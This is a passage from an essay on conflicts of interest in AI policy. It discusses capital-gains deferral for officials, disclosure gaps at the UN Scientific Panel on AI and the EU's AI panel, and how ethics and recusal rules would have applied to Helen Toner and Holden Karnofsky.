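
or a little less if some of the gain fell into a lower tax band. The analyst has to pay this for the year in which she sells, which leaves her $1,524,000 to invest. The official can reinvest the full $2 million. She will probably owe the tax eventually, so the deferral works like an interest-free loan from the government. If the $476,000 earned 5% a year for ten years, it would grow by about $299,000 before tax.

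The deferral gives some analysts a reason to keep their shares. An analyst who expects a government job in two years can sell now and pay $476,000 in tax, or she can keep her shares while she writes about AI policy, then sell them in office and defer the tax. Waiting saves her money if the share price holds up, but it prolongs her conflict of interest through years when she may not have to tell the public what she owns.

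Congress excluded temporary officials with Sacks's status from the tax deferral, which supports his claim that selling was expensive. Extending the deferral to think tanks would require a new law and a way to decide who counts as a policy analyst. Analysts who planned to give the money to charity can avoid the tax by donating the shares instead of selling them, but those who need the money to buy a house cannot do this.

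### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who write an annual report for governments on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The UN General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, and they elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

Diplomats had strengthened the panel's disclosure rule during negotiations the year before. One draft only encouraged candidates to disclose their conflicts of interest (United Nations, 2025). A later draft required it (United Nations, 2025), and the final resolution obliges members to keep disclosing after their appointment. But the resolution dropped the earlier draft's reference to "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. It also doesn't specify who reviews the declarations, when members must recuse themselves, whether the public may read the declarations,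 or what happens if a member leaves something out.

Governments left most of this to the panel. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed procedures and settled for a vague resolution. At the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, all the member governments meet to decide the rules, including those on conflicts of interest. Oweke found wide agreement that the AI panel should be independent of big technology companies, yet four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. The resolution allows this, as long as no more than two members share an affiliation.

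Some early objections concerned governments, not companies. According to the United Nations, Ukraine abstained from the vote on the appointments because of a potential conflict of interest, saying that the expert Russia had nominated managed a leading state-owned bank. At the same meeting, one speaker urged the panel's members to publish their procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. When the panel first met in March, Secretary-General António Guterres told members that "conflict-of-interest safeguards" supported their independence, according to a UN transcript.

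The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report in July without any declarations of individual members' interests. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised this omission in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave or any conditions they set. The critics, all from Umeå University in Sweden, stressed that none of this was evidence that anyone had captured the panel. Below the article, they disclosed that Virginia Dignum had served on the UN body that proposed the panel, and the publisher disclosed that it had also received Omidyar money.

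On its *FAQ* page for the panel, the UN relies on the protections that members must disclose their interests and that they serve in a personal capacity. Neither answers the criticism, because readers can't see the declarations, and a member who works for a technology company is still paid by that company while serving in a personal capacity.

Tucker and colleagues compared the AI panel with three other international bodies. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the EU, puts each expert's declaration in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues wanted the AI panel to publish itemised declarations and to have a standing committee with rules on recusal.

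They were right to ask for both publication of members' interests and the removal of conflicted members from chapters. Publication lets outsiders notice what a member has left out, but readers must still work out how far to discount the report. If the committee takes a conflicted member off a chapter, they don't have to. The panel could easily do without four people on a chapter about AI companies' safety tests, whereas a think tank with two AI specialists might have to drop the subject if it applied the same rule.

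The EU set a higher standard for the scientific panel that advises on its AI law. Under the panel's rules, experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems, and their declarations of interest should be public (European Union, 2025). A current employee of an AI developer could hardly meet that standard. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that Bengio sits on both the EU and UN panels, so the public should be able to read his EU declaration even though the UN resolution does not require publication.

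In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A tie to a company's funder is usually weaker than a tie to the company, and an acknowledged conflict doesn't mean the July report was biased. Still, the panel would have been in a stronger position if it had disclosed such ties before a newspaper did.

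The UN may have checked its candidates more carefully than the resolution required. Kahl reported that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before making nominations and agreed on recusals or other measures where necessary. If so, it already knows who should be recused from which matters and could publish that list without collecting new information.

Kahl was mainly interested in Bengio's roles in Britain, where the government has also said little. Bengio joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a government research-funding programme, which later awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, for a project he leads. When a member of the House of Lords asked about this in October 2026, the government answered that the board had no role in choosing individual grants. It didn't answer the part of the question about board members' declarations and recusals, so the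 public can't check whether or how it handled the overlap between Bengio's roles. The grant went to LawZero, not to Bengio personally, and Kahl made no allegation against him.

The UN panel does not appear to have published any rules on its members' conflicts of interest by early December 2026.

### What the rules would have changed for Toner and Karnofsky

Helen Toner's seat on OpenAI's board was unpaid and came with no shares, so a rule about money would not have covered it, but Brookings' policy would have. If CSET had used the same policy in 2021, Toner would have needed approval for the seat, and her managers could have approved it on the condition that she stay out of research comparing AI developers. They could also have approved it without conditions. The policy would then have guaranteed only a disclosure in the paper, which would not have satisfied Sam Altman.

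A recusal rule modelled on section 208 would have made more difference. The law treats an organisation's financial interests as those of its directors, so an official on OpenAI's board could not have worked on a government assessment of the company without a waiver. An equivalent rule at CSET would have kept Toner off the case study that angered Altman. But such a rule also stops directors from publicly criticising the companies they govern, which most people who want strict rules do not intend.

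Carnegie had already told readers about Karnofsky's marriage and his wife's shares. Brookings' rules on publication would have added little to that disclosure, and the UN's would have added nothing. RAND's health rules, applied to AI, would have required an estimate of the shares' value, or a statement that nobody could readily determine it. They would also have let the general counsel's office take him off the work or make selling the shares a condition of his job, though his wife could still have refused to sell.

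If he had been a government official, Section 208 would have barred him, without a waiver, from his main project on safety requirements for the few companies that build the most advanced models. The law treats a spouse's shares as the official's own, and the exemption for small holdings would not have applied because Anthropic was still private in 2024. The law would also have covered any period in which he was negotiating with Anthropic for the job he started in January 2025, though it isn't publicly known when those talks began.

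Senior US officials must tell their ethics office within three business days of starting to negotiate for a private-sector job. Think tanks could adopt a similar rule at little cost. An analyst would tell her employer when she began negotiating, and the employer could move her to other work until she took the job or turned it down.

If Toner and Karnofsky had both testified about AI developers, the House rule would have required Toner to declare her unpaid board seat, but not Karnofsky to declare his wife's shares in two of the companies.
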